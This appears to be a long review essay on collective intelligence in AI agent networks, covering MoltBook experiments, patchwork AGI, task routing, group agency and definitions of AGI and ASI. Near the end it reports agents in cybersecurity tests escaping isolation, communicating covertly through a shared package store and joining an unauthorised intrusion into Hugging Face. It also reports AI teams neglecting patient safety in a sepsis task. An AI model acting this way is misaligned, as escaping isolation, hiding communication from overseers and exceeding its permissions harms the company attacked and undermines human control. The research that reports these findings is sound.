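MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tested whether so many agents would solve problems together without anyone organising them. They posted 2,158 very hard academic questions on the network. At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19 per cent of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14 per cent. Two of the models that run many of the agents got 7.0 and 15.7 per cent right when asked directly.

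The scores are low mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments. Of the 35 posts that did, four had a comment with the right answer, and three discussions reached the right answer. One single model solved five of the same 35, and the other solved seven. These differences are too small to show whether discussion helped or harmed. Three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

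Results were similar on easier tasks. Li and colleagues posted 103 school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts scattered among several comments, and 93 received no reply. Agents made 12 attempts at the other ten, and 11 were correct. In another test, agents only had to comment with the next number in a count. Of 50 such posts, 35 received no reply, and only six of the 17 comments on the rest continued the count correctly.

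Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence. The experiment supports this, but it is weak evidence of how well the agents could work together if they tried. Nobody had asked them to solve problems, and a question that nobody answers uses almost no computation. The comparison therefore favoured the single models, whereas such comparisons usually give the group more computation.

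### Coordination is not the same as superiority

Psychologists' question of whether a group is more than a collection of individuals can also be posed mathematically. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had ten agents each choose a number, aiming for a total that matched a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is too high and all ten agents subtract 5, it falls by 50 and may now be too low. When all the agents react alike, the total can swing back and forth without ever hitting the target, so they need to behave differently from one another.

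Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. If someone tosses two coins, for example, seeing one of them tells you nothing about whether they match, but seeing both tells you for certain. One of his measures compares how well the group's current error predicts its next one with how well the agents' separate choices do:

$$S = I(V_t;\,V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t};\,V_{t+1})$$

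*V<sub>t</sub>* is the group's error in round *t*, *X<sub>k,t</sub>* is agent *k*'s choice, and *I* is the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. A positive *S* means the whole is more informative than its parts added together.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. On this measure, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups showed a significant effect, no more than chance would produce. The combined results were clearly positive, so there seems to have been a weak tendency across many groups. Giving each agent a personality made the agents behave more distinctly. Adding an instruction to think about what the others might do made their choices more closely related to the group's next error.

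None of this made the groups significantly more successful. Groups did better when synergy went together with a shared direction, but neither predicted success on its own. Riedl says he was not testing whether a team beats a single agent, and this game would be a poor test of that. One agent in control of the whole total could find any target between 1 and 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time. A group can therefore be measurably coordinated and still be a bad way to do the job.

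*Factors of Collective Intelligence* (Chmait, Dowe and colleagues, 2016) compared groups of simple programs with the same number of programs working in isolation. The programs were placed on a grid where a good object and an evil one moved around. They gained reward near the good object, lost it near the evil one, and could see only the neighbouring cells. On a grid of about 100 cells, programs that moved towards the best cell in sight averaged 0.34 alone and 0.38 when ten of them pooled what they saw. On a grid of about 900 cells, the averages were 0.04 and 0.21.

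The advantage came from information that no program had alone, as it did for He and colleagues' agents. When Chmait and colleagues started every program next to the good object, which left little need to search, these groups did no better than isolated programs. The best way to cooperate depended on the size of the grid. In the small grid, it was best to follow an expert program that knew where the good object would go. In the large one, programs seldom met the expert, and pooling observations worked far better. Because the tasks were all of one kind, they show when sharing information helps with searching but don't test whether a collective has broad ability.

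### Societies of agents

Some researchers expect much larger gains from interaction than these experiments have found. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026) that the next great increase in intelligence will come from societies of people and AI agents rather than from a single enormous mind. They say earlier leaps, such as language and writing, also created new ways for many minds to work together. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand the economy that his records helped to run.

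Evans and colleagues cite evidence that AI models trained to reason start to produce something like a debate, in which different points of view question and correct one another. Encouraging this made the models more accurate on hard problems. They therefore want developers to borrow from human institutions. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, no matter who fills them. AI agents could have similar roles and check one another.

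The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and that the two might now roughly cancel out, leaving both people and AI agents unable to get much further. He thinks researchers should find out whether this is true before building on analogies with human society. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people who stand to gain from them.

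Holme's suggestion that progress may have stalled looks wrong, because AI has since solved problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture. But his doubt about the analogy is well founded. The history of writing and institutions shows that interaction can be enormously valuable, but it doesn't show that any particular society of agents will benefit from it, and MoltBook's agents mostly ignored one another. The debates inside reasoning models also partly weaken the case for teams. If a single model can work through opposing arguments, it may get much of the benefit of discussion without the overhead of sending messages. That would help to explain why separate agents with the same evidence gain so little from debate.

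### How teams behave

Teams can also prioritise different goals from their members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with individual agents on 12 tasks and found that teams could be more effective but less ethical. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used five of Anthropic's Claude models to investigate why.

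In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety target. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

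A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of nine copies of the same model (one manager and eight programmers). With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. The manager gave each programmer one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Agents often kept to their own assignments, which is sensible in itself but can leave nobody responsible for the patients. The single agent's average advantage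 across the five models was 24 points, which fell to 4 after the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing.

Those figures are not conclusive, because they come from a statistical model and rely on another AI model's judgement of the agents' behaviour from their records. The experiments with different team structures are better evidence. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, helped much more. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification from the manager, and brought the teams back to about the level of single agents without any change to the models.

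The gap was also hard to predict from one task to another. Srinivasan and colleagues had the same models build a program that recommended news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference on this task, and the order of the models changed. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing Mythos Preview alone would not have revealed either result, and testing it in a team on the news task would not have revealed its large gap on the sepsis task.

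## Can narrow AI tools add up to a general system?

The AI teams described so far were mostly made up of copies of one model, or of models that could all attempt the whole task. A general system might instead combine tools that each do one kind of work. For a long time nearly all useful AI was narrow, with one program to translate text and another to recognise faces. If enough of these programs together covered every kind of task, the set would be general in coverage, even though no single program was.

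### General intelligence as a set of services

The best-known version of this idea comes from K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He observed that companies mostly supply AI as services, such as translation or internet search, and that complicated services combine simpler ones. His model, comprehensive AI services, extends this trend until services cover practically every task, without any single agent having to be able to do everything.

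The set of services is general because it includes services that develop new ones. If someone requests something that no existing service can do, development services interpret the request, clarify it with the user, propose a design, build and test it, and improve it after people have used it. Drexler argues that AI could take over this work in steps, since AI research consists of human tasks and AI is gradually automating those. He takes general intelligence to be the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of knowledge and abilities, so a set of services that keeps expanding in this way would have it.

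In this model, a "narrow" service performs a narrow task but may have broad knowledge. Translating a book about the history of dyes requires some knowledge of chemistry, for example, and Drexler expects translation services to draw on enormous general knowledge even though they only translate. This makes the model more plausible, but such services are far from simple tools.

Drexler's main evidence that the work can be divided comes from human organisations. A chemical company's chemists, accountants and engineers can train at the same time and mostly work separately, because each needs little of the others' knowledge. He infers that a single system doing all their work would need similar internal divisions, which would be harder to see. In 2019 he found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. That is much easier to imagine now that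 one language model can answer questions about organic chemistry and also draft the company's letters.

### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly argue that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills and tools. They call this patchwork AGI. The agents would pass each task to whichever of them does it best, and would split up tasks that none of them could do alone.

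Nobody would have to plan such a system. Companies would release agents for their own purposes, shared technical standards would let the agents find and use one another, and eventually the network as a whole could do what a person can. This might happen gradually, or suddenly through a better method of assigning tasks. Drexler describes services that people deliberately develop, whereas Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a network that becomes generally capable without anyone noticing.

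In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, agent A receives a request for a financial report and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a summary. None of the four can produce the report alone, so Tomašev and colleagues count financial analysis as an ability that only the group has.

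The example depends on each agent having only some of the tools. If D could also search the web and read filings, it might write the whole report by itself. Similarly, in He and colleagues' experiments, teams pooled scattered facts very well but did almost no better than a single agent that had all the facts from the start.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs that a patchwork AGI has emerged:

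- The network routinely solves tasks that no agent in it can solve alone, across enough different domains to count as general.
- The most capable groups of agents take on increasingly complex tasks, and new combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents settle into stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

The first sign, that a network solves a task no member could solve alone, detects gains from interaction but misses coverage. If a network had an agent for every human task and sent each task to the right agent, it would be as useful as an AGI but would not show this sign, although passing tasks to the best agent is the first mechanism that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Testing the whole network on a broad range of tasks would detect both coverage and gains from interaction. The third sign is easier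 to observe but could have other causes, since agents that handle payments might also form a stable cluster.

Including people in the network complicates the definition further, because a network that could hire a person for anything it couldn't do would trivially match human ability. Tomašev and colleagues would still call such a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

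### What a router adds

The main objection to both proposals is that the generality belongs to whatever assigns the tasks. A phone with a hundred apps can do many things, but its owner has to know which app to open. If a program chooses instead, that program may seem to be the intelligent part.

The formulas for capability and spread can test this. Suppose there are two tools, and each solves every task up to difficulty 10 in its own half of the task types and nothing in the other half. Either tool alone is like the repair shop's specialist, with a capability of 5 and a spread of 5. Now add a router that picks the right tool with probability *r*, however difficult the task is. The pair solves a share *r* of the tasks at every level up to 10, so:

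$$\Psi = 10r \qquad M = \int_0^{10} h\,r\,dh = 50r \qquad S = \sqrt{100r - 100r^2} = 10\sqrt{r(1-r)}$$

| Chance that the router is right | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

The pair is fully general up to difficulty 10 with a perfect router, but no better than one tool if the routing is random, as by a coin toss. The objection is right that the tools are not general by themselves. Only the combination of tools and router is general, because the router solves nothing without the tools and so has a capability of zero on its own.

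A router can also be much less capable than the system it is part of, because sorting tasks is often easier than doing them. A receptionist at a repair shop can tell an oven from a washing machine without being able to repair either. Routing gets harder as the tools get narrower. With a hundred tools that each cover one per cent of the task types, choosing at random gives a capability of 0.1, so nearly all of the system's capability depends on choosing well.

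Sometimes most of the work in solving a problem is deciding which specialist should handle it. A patient with chest pain may need a heart specialist or a digestive specialist, and finding out which is a large part of the diagnosis. A router that could do this reliably would need much of what the specialists know, so the objection succeeds in these cases. But if answers are easy to check, the system can skip the router, run every tool and keep the answer that passes. With a hundred tools, this takes a hundred times as much computation as running one.

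Mistakes also accumulate over several steps. If a job has ten pieces, each with a 90 per cent chance of reaching the right agent, and nobody corrects errors, all ten will reach the right agent only about 35 per cent of the time.

Drexler's model suggests a reply to the objection, that assigning tasks is one more service and can itself be narrow. A program can represent every task and service as a list of numbers, with similar ones close together, and then pick the service nearest to the task. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, recommends products this way on a scale of billions, and few people would call its matching program generally intelligent. But shopping is an easy case, since customers can ignore unsuitable suggestions. The method also assumes that tasks which look alike need the same service, whereas the two patients with chest pain need different ones.

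Drexler also has evidence that people need not divide the work. He describes a 2017 translation program with thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that chose a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts all started with the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. Many language models now have a similar structure. The translation program shows that a system can learn to divide its own work, but it is weaker evidence that separately built tools can be combined, because its experts and the component that chose between them were trained together for one task.

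### Tasks that fit no tool

Even a perfect router cannot help with a task that no tool can do. If the two tools each cover 40 per cent of the task types and neither covers the other 20 per cent, perfect routing gives a capability of 8 and a spread of 4.

Drexler pictures services as tiles on a floor that represents all possible tasks. A task that falls between tiles lands on a lower layer of services that can train a new tool for it. Below that, research services look for new designs, training methods and data. Each layer covers more tasks than the one above but is slower and more expensive.

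This is the most important part of Drexler's answer, but it means the system is general only if the development services can produce tools for a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. That ability is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. Drexler expects these services to be combinations of narrower ones, such as one that recommends a network design and another that selects a learning method. Human economies show that something like this can work, since nobody who helps to build a power station understands all of it. But when an economy needs new kinds of work done, it relies on people, and almost anyone can learn a new job. Drexler's model does not show that a system whose components cannot learn outside their speciality could adapt in the same way.

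Developing a tool also takes time and data. A company with a million invoices to process can wait for a new tool and has plenty of examples to train it on. But a hospital facing an unknown disease has few cases to learn from and patients who need treatment now.

Other tasks are hard to divide. A translated pun has to work in both sound and meaning, and a tool that searched only for matching sounds and another that searched only for matching meanings might never suggest the same phrase. Drexler can avoid this problem by leaving the whole translation to one service with broad knowledge. That is sensible, but the system's components become less narrow as more tasks need such a service.

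### Specialists against generalists

A large simulation suggests that neither specialists nor generalists always make the better group. In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) ran about 1.7 million trials with groups of 2 to 16 simple search programs. Each group tried to maximise its score on one of 30 mathematical tasks by adjusting 32 variables, divided equally among its programs. Generalists could take account of many other programs' variables, while specialists could take account of few or none.

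The outcome depended on how far a program could move each variable in one step. The table gives the average scores, out of 1, for groups of eight.

| Largest change per step | Specialists with no connections | Generalists who were all connected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the variable's range | 0.956 | 0.896 |
| 1% | 0.937 | 0.873 |
| 0.1% | 0.628 | 0.674 |

Meluso and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of combinations each program has to consider. Every connection makes a program's problem bigger, and a program that can search widely does better with a small one. If a program can make only tiny moves, it mainly needs an accurate estimate of which direction improves the group's result, and more connections improve that estimate. With the middle limit, the specialists scored higher but took 76 steps to settle, compared with 59 for the generalists.

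The type of task mattered too. Dense connections went with better results when the programs had to coordinate choices that depended on one another. When objectives conflicted, sparser networks did better, with a few generalists mediating between specialists. The size of these effects is hard to judge because Meluso and colleagues' figures include the effect of the task type itself. Averaged over all types of task, the connections made little difference.

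The simulation only partly tests whether narrow tools can add up to a general system, because no program had a skill that the others lacked. All the programs in a group were equally good at searching, and the specialists differed only in how few of the other programs they could interpret. The results do suggest that a network with the same connections for every task would probably perform unevenly across tasks, so a patchwork of narrow tools would have to change its connections to suit each task.

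### Thresholds in coordination

Complementary skills are central to an economic model by two economists and Shane Legg, co-author of the Legg–Hutter score. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give each worker one score for coding, one for writing and one for coordination, meaning how well the worker functions as part of a larger group. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, a type of average that a single weak skill pulls down sharply:

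$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8 alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 in each skill and have a competence of 5. An all-rounder who scores 4 in both would be more competent than either specialist alone but less competent than the pair. Testing workers one at a time could therefore mislead an employer about which team to hire.

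This supports the idea that weaker members can together outperform a more capable one. In the model, however, the specialists who complement one another are people. There is only one type of AI, which firms can copy without limit, and every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses. The result is about how human teams might compete with a general AI, and offers only suggestive evidence about teams of narrow AI tools.

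The model also includes people who are poor at both coding and writing but excellent at coordination. They are the least competent workers when alone, but adding one to a team of six specialists raises its output from about 83 to 91. Like a router, such a person can do little of the work but makes the group more productive.

Coordination also limits how large a firm can usefully become. If *c* is the members' average coordination score, output per worker peaks when the number of workers is:

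$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

The best size is 6 workers when *c* is 0.75, about 17 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. When *c* is above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. If AI agents crossed this threshold in a large enough market, production would shift from many small firms to one giant AI firm. A rise in *c* from 0.99 to 1.01 would be enough to cause this shift, but it might hardly show in tests of individual agents.

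Imas and colleagues present this as a scenario, not a forecast, and note that regulation and competition between AI providers would probably prevent it. The sharp threshold also follows from the formula they chose. Current agents seem to be well below it. In measurements that Imas and colleagues cite, a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, while the threshold is a power of 1. At those rates, ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. They may also finish sooner, which the measurements don't account for.

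A physics-style model in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, September 2026) has a different threshold, which concerns how agents settle into roles. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses "Go" or "Defer". If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If one goes and the other defers, the one that goes gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that each toss a coin average 2.5, so they gain by taking different roles, as a planner and an executor might. To do this, they have to know who should take which role.

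In the model, each agent's past choices leave a lasting record, which the agents it meets see imperfectly. Agents with a history of going tend to go again, which strengthens the record. The strength of this feedback is the product of four factors: how long records last, how clearly agents see them, how well agents interpret what they see, and how strongly shared conventions tie records to roles. Chance differences between agents fade if the product is below 1 and grow into stable roles if it is above 1. In a simplified example, a difference multiplied by 0.9 each round shrinks to about a third of its size in ten rounds, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows to 2.6 times its size.

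Because the factors multiply, making the records easier to read can push the group over the threshold without any change in the agents. Tests of individual agents would not predict this. But agents below a minimum level of ability cannot sustain roles, no matter how good the coordination is. The roles all appear at once if their conventions are equally strong, but they can appear one by one if some conventions are stronger than others.

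Puelma Touzel connects this transition to patchwork AGI, but the connection is loose. The model is purely theoretical, and it produces a division of roles in a simple game. A group with clear roles can still be limited to one kind of job.

Agents have organised themselves on a large scale at least once. Imas and colleagues report that in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents discovered a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They posted 70,000 messages, many about false beliefs they had come to share about how the tests were graded, and 700 agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can evidently coordinate without a planned router. But this was one kind of task, so it is not evidence that the group had broader abilities than its members.

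### Do general models still need specialists?

The patchwork hypothesis assumes that single models are too uneven to be general. Tomašev and colleagues say that no model comes close to having all the abilities AGI would need, that models make trivial mistakes alongside doctoral-level reasoning, and that most cannot complete software tasks that take a person three hours. This description is now badly out of date. The three-hour limit no longer holds, GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, and GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 is nearly perfect.

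So far, single models have become broadly capable before models have learned to coordinate well, which is roughly the reverse of what the hypothesis suggests. Imas and colleagues say that current models are beginning to match or exceed people in many domains but are still fairly poor at coordinating. They cite Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who attributes less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents rather than to single agents that can work on a problem for longer.

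Single models still struggle with long tasks. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 and 2026 in which models completed 67 per cent of self-contained professional tasks but only 24 per cent of tasks with many steps. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap. Combining narrow tools would not obviously close the rest of it, because long tasks also give a router more chances to make a mistake and agents more chances to lose information.

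The economic case for specialists is stronger because it holds even if general models are good at everything. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, and that specialised models may stay slightly cheaper even if its price falls. Suppose a general model costs 10 cents per task and is always right. Specialists cost 1 cent per task, and a router that picks the right one nine times in ten adds half a cent. If a free check catches every mistake and sends those tasks to the general model, the average cost is 2.5 cents, a saving of 75%. If the general model's price falls to 2 cents, the average cost is 1.7 cents and the saving shrinks to 15%.

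Without such a check, the specialists save 8.5 cents per task at the original price but fail one task in ten. They are then worth using only if a failure costs less than 85 cents, which might be true of sorting customers' emails but not of prescribing drugs.

In the model of Imas and colleagues, human specialists can keep their jobs even when AI is better at everything, because their wages can fall until employing them is worthwhile. Narrow software has less protection because it runs on the same kind of computers as a general model. If the general model does more with the same computing power, there is little reason to run the narrow tool. To stay in use, a specialist tool has to be cheaper or better at its own job, as AlphaFold was.

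A tool may also have access that a general model lacks, such as permission to read a hospital's records or control of a robot. But a general model with the same access could often replace the tool. The specialists in a future network might therefore be copies of one general model with different permissions, and the network would then no longer be made of narrow parts.

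## What counts as one intelligent system, and with whom should it be compared?

A thousand copies of one general model could count as a single intelligent system or as a thousand. The goal-based definition allows both, because anything that receives observations and responds with actions can have a score, whether it is one copy, all the copies together or a company that uses them. Someone first has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and this decision alone can change the score.

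### One model with four boundaries

Suppose an AI model works for small companies that each give it the same 100 office jobs. It can do 40 of them just by reading and writing. With accounting software and a search engine it can do 65, but only half the companies have these tools. Ten copies with the tools can do 80 if they divide up the longest documents. The staff make another 12 jobs possible by phoning suppliers and signing contracts, but they also wrongly overrule the copies on four jobs, so the total is 88.

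| Inside the boundary | Jobs done where the company has the tools | Jobs done where it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 65 | 40 | 52.5 |
| The model and its tools | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Ten copies and their tools | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The copies, their tools and the staff | 88 | 88 | 88 |

The model is the same in every row. If only the model counts as the system, the tools are part of its surroundings, and it does worse where they are missing. If the tools count as part of the system, it has them at every company.

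None of these averages is wrong. Someone choosing a model without knowing what software it will have needs the 52.5, while someone who wants to know how much work will get done needs the 88. Neither figure shows how much the AI contributes. If the staff could do 70 of the jobs alone, the AI adds only 18. A wider boundary also tends to include more resources. For example, ten copies may use ten times as much computing power as one copy to do 15 more jobs.

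Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If he uses it to feel his way in the dark, the stick works like a longer arm, but if he is examining it, it is just another object. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on the observer instead of the system. The objection is not very serious, at least for scores. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from her speed relative to the ground, but both are facts. The scores of 52.5 and 65 are also both facts once the boundary is clear.

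Widening the boundary to include people causes a different problem, because their goals may conflict. If the sales staff want to promise a customer early delivery and the warehouse staff want to prevent it, it is unclear whether the whole system has a goal by which anyone could score it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes agentic systems in terms of how humans, AI agents and their environment interact, which implies a boundary at least as wide as the one in the last row of the table.

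### When a group's views differ from its members'

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some groups have goals and beliefs of their own, which their members may not share. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. All three agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

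| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker's views are consistent, but the majority views are not, because each of the three conditions has majority support while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

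List and Pettit proved that no voting rule for connected questions like these can do all of the following: accept any consistent views that members may hold, count every member equally, settle each question in the same way using only the votes on that question, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views. Requiring a larger majority removes the contradiction but can leave the group with no view on some questions. With four questions, a view would need more than three quarters of the votes. These workers would then agree to keep the pay rise but would have no collective view on the danger, the guard or the loss.

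The company could instead vote only on the three conditions and accept whatever follows. It would then give up the pay rise, although no worker thinks it should. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that a rational group's judgement on a question cannot generally depend only on its members' judgements on that question. The workers' votes on the conditions, together with the rule they adopted, still fully determine the company's decision, so a "group mind" is less mysterious than it may sound.

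List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts anything as an agent if it has beliefs about the world and goals that it pursues in light of those beliefs. He argues that some groups are agents because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. He excludes the pedestrians on a street, and also workers on strike, because the individual workers' goals are enough to explain the strike. He also suggests that group agency could be a special case of artificial intelligence.

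But members may not vote honestly. Worker 1 wants to keep the pay rise and can do so by claiming that the danger is not serious, since the majority will then reject that condition. Either of the others could also save the pay rise by changing one vote. If Worker 1 did this, the company would officially believe that there is no serious danger, even though two of its three workers believe there is. One worker's tactics would best explain that result, without assuming that the company itself reasons.

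*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test, based on the force of a court's precedents, and finds no gap between the group's attitudes and its members' attitudes. A court is only one kind of group, and a company with fixed procedures and high staff turnover might give a different result. But the voting paradox shows only that a group can have official views that its members reject, which does not by itself establish that any actual group has a mind of its own.

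### Goals of different sizes

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin draws the boundary around whatever parts work together towards a goal. He compares individuals by how far away in space and time they can measure and try to influence events. A tick responds to little beyond its immediate surroundings. A dog has a good memory but probably cannot care about what will happen in the next town or next month. People sometimes work towards goals that are decades away or concern the whole planet.

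On this view, groups of cells also have goals. If researchers scramble the positions of a tadpole's facial organs, the eyes and jaws move along unusual paths and stop once they have formed a largely normal frog face. A single cell has no use for the shape of a face, so Levin attributes the goal to the cells as a group. In cancer, he argues, cells lose electrical contact with their neighbours and go back to maintaining only themselves. He describes this as the self shrinking from a body to one cell, rather than the cells becoming more selfish.

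Experiments support part of this account. Changing the voltage of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles was enough to make pigment cells spread as a cancer does, and an opposite change in voltage stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results are good evidence that communication between cells affects whether they maintain a body, but weaker evidence that the cells have a goal, because that is a further interpretation of the same behaviour.

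Levin's boundaries can overlap. A swarm, the animals in it, their organs and their cells can all be individuals at once, and their goals may conflict. In the office example, the single model, the ten copies and the whole company could all count as individuals, so nobody would have to choose between them.

Identifying a system's goals is much harder, as Levin acknowledges. Abel and colleagues note that any behaviour fits some goal, so even a rock might "want" to roll downhill. If so, we cannot use goals to decide where one system ends and another begins. The best reply is to interfere with the system and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. The tadpole's face reaches much the same form from many starting positions, while a rock that hits a wall stops. This test works well for a fixed target such as a face, but less well for a company, which may respond to an obstacle by changing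 its target.

The size of a system's goals is also distinct from the breadth of its abilities. A network that keeps satellite clocks synchronised works on a planetary scale but can do only one thing. A dog's goals are far smaller, but it can find food, herd sheep and recognise its owner's moods.

### Is intelligence ever a property of an individual?

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, rather than to the agent alone. They compare it to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, which will light any bulb that someone screws in, but only if all three parts are present. The disposition to light bulbs therefore belongs to the whole circuit. Similarly, a person's performance usually depends on tools, language and other people.

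Barack and Jaegle go too far when they infer that intelligence is specific to a task and a context, and that there is no single scale on which to compare different agents. An electrician can put two batteries in the same circuit, one after the other, and see which keeps the bulb lit for longer. Researchers can likewise give two people or two AI models the same tools and colleagues, and repeat the comparison in many contexts. A person who learns quickly in all of them carries some ability from one to the next. The analogy does show that a score means little unless we know which contexts it covers.

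*Socially-Minded Intelligence* (Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, 2024) extends Legg and Hutter's definition to groups whose members share goals and act together. It also counts other people as part of each member's intelligence. Suppose a plane crash leaves you on a desert island with strangers, and you want to get home. It helps if the survivors can split into parties to look for food and explore, and if you can leave the group should it decide to stay for ever. It matters that you can act as an individual or as a member of the group, as the situation demands.

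The group that works best as a whole does not always best serve each member's goals. A researcher who wants to be first author of many papers might do better in a fragmented laboratory than in a united one that shares credit equally. Bingley and colleagues therefore propose measuring a person's socially minded intelligence from her ability to work with others, how much the people around her identify with her, and how well their goals match hers.

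On this measure, people can become more intelligent without changing in any way. However good someone is with people, she has no socially minded intelligence while she is alone on the island, but gains some when a friendly crew arrives. It seems more natural to say that her opportunities have improved. As with Patel's example of Stalin, intelligence becomes hard to distinguish from having helpful people around. Bingley and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring a person's own ability separately, and a researcher who reported both figures could show which had changed.

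### The median person or a whole research field

Whether an AI system is superhuman depends on which humans it has to beat. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose contributors include Legg and Hutter, uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually every kind of task, even when the experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must be perhaps ten times faster. A group of 20,000 experts, for example, would do 200,000 years of work, or about 5,000 full careers, and the ASI would have to do better in about a year.

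The standard includes a date because better technology makes people more capable. Without a date, the experts could build an ASI and use it to solve the problem, and no AI would then be certain to outperform them. Genewein and colleagues chose a collective standard to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives, since one ASI might consist of millions of copies. A system that outperforms whole organisations is clearly superhuman, however one counts its members.

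They also considered defining ASI as a system that would do equally well with or without the help of a large group of humans. In the office example, the ten copies do 80 jobs alone and 88 with the staff, so they would fail this test. Genewein and colleagues rejected the definition, partly because it might set a much higher standard still if people can use AI to extend their own abilities.

By contrast, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, compare AI with individuals at every level. "Competent" AI matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The "Competent" level differs slightly from Genewein and colleagues' AGI, although they equate the two, because the median skilled translator can translate Finnish well and the median person cannot translate it at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel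 criticise these levels for treating a system as either narrow or general, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied these are.

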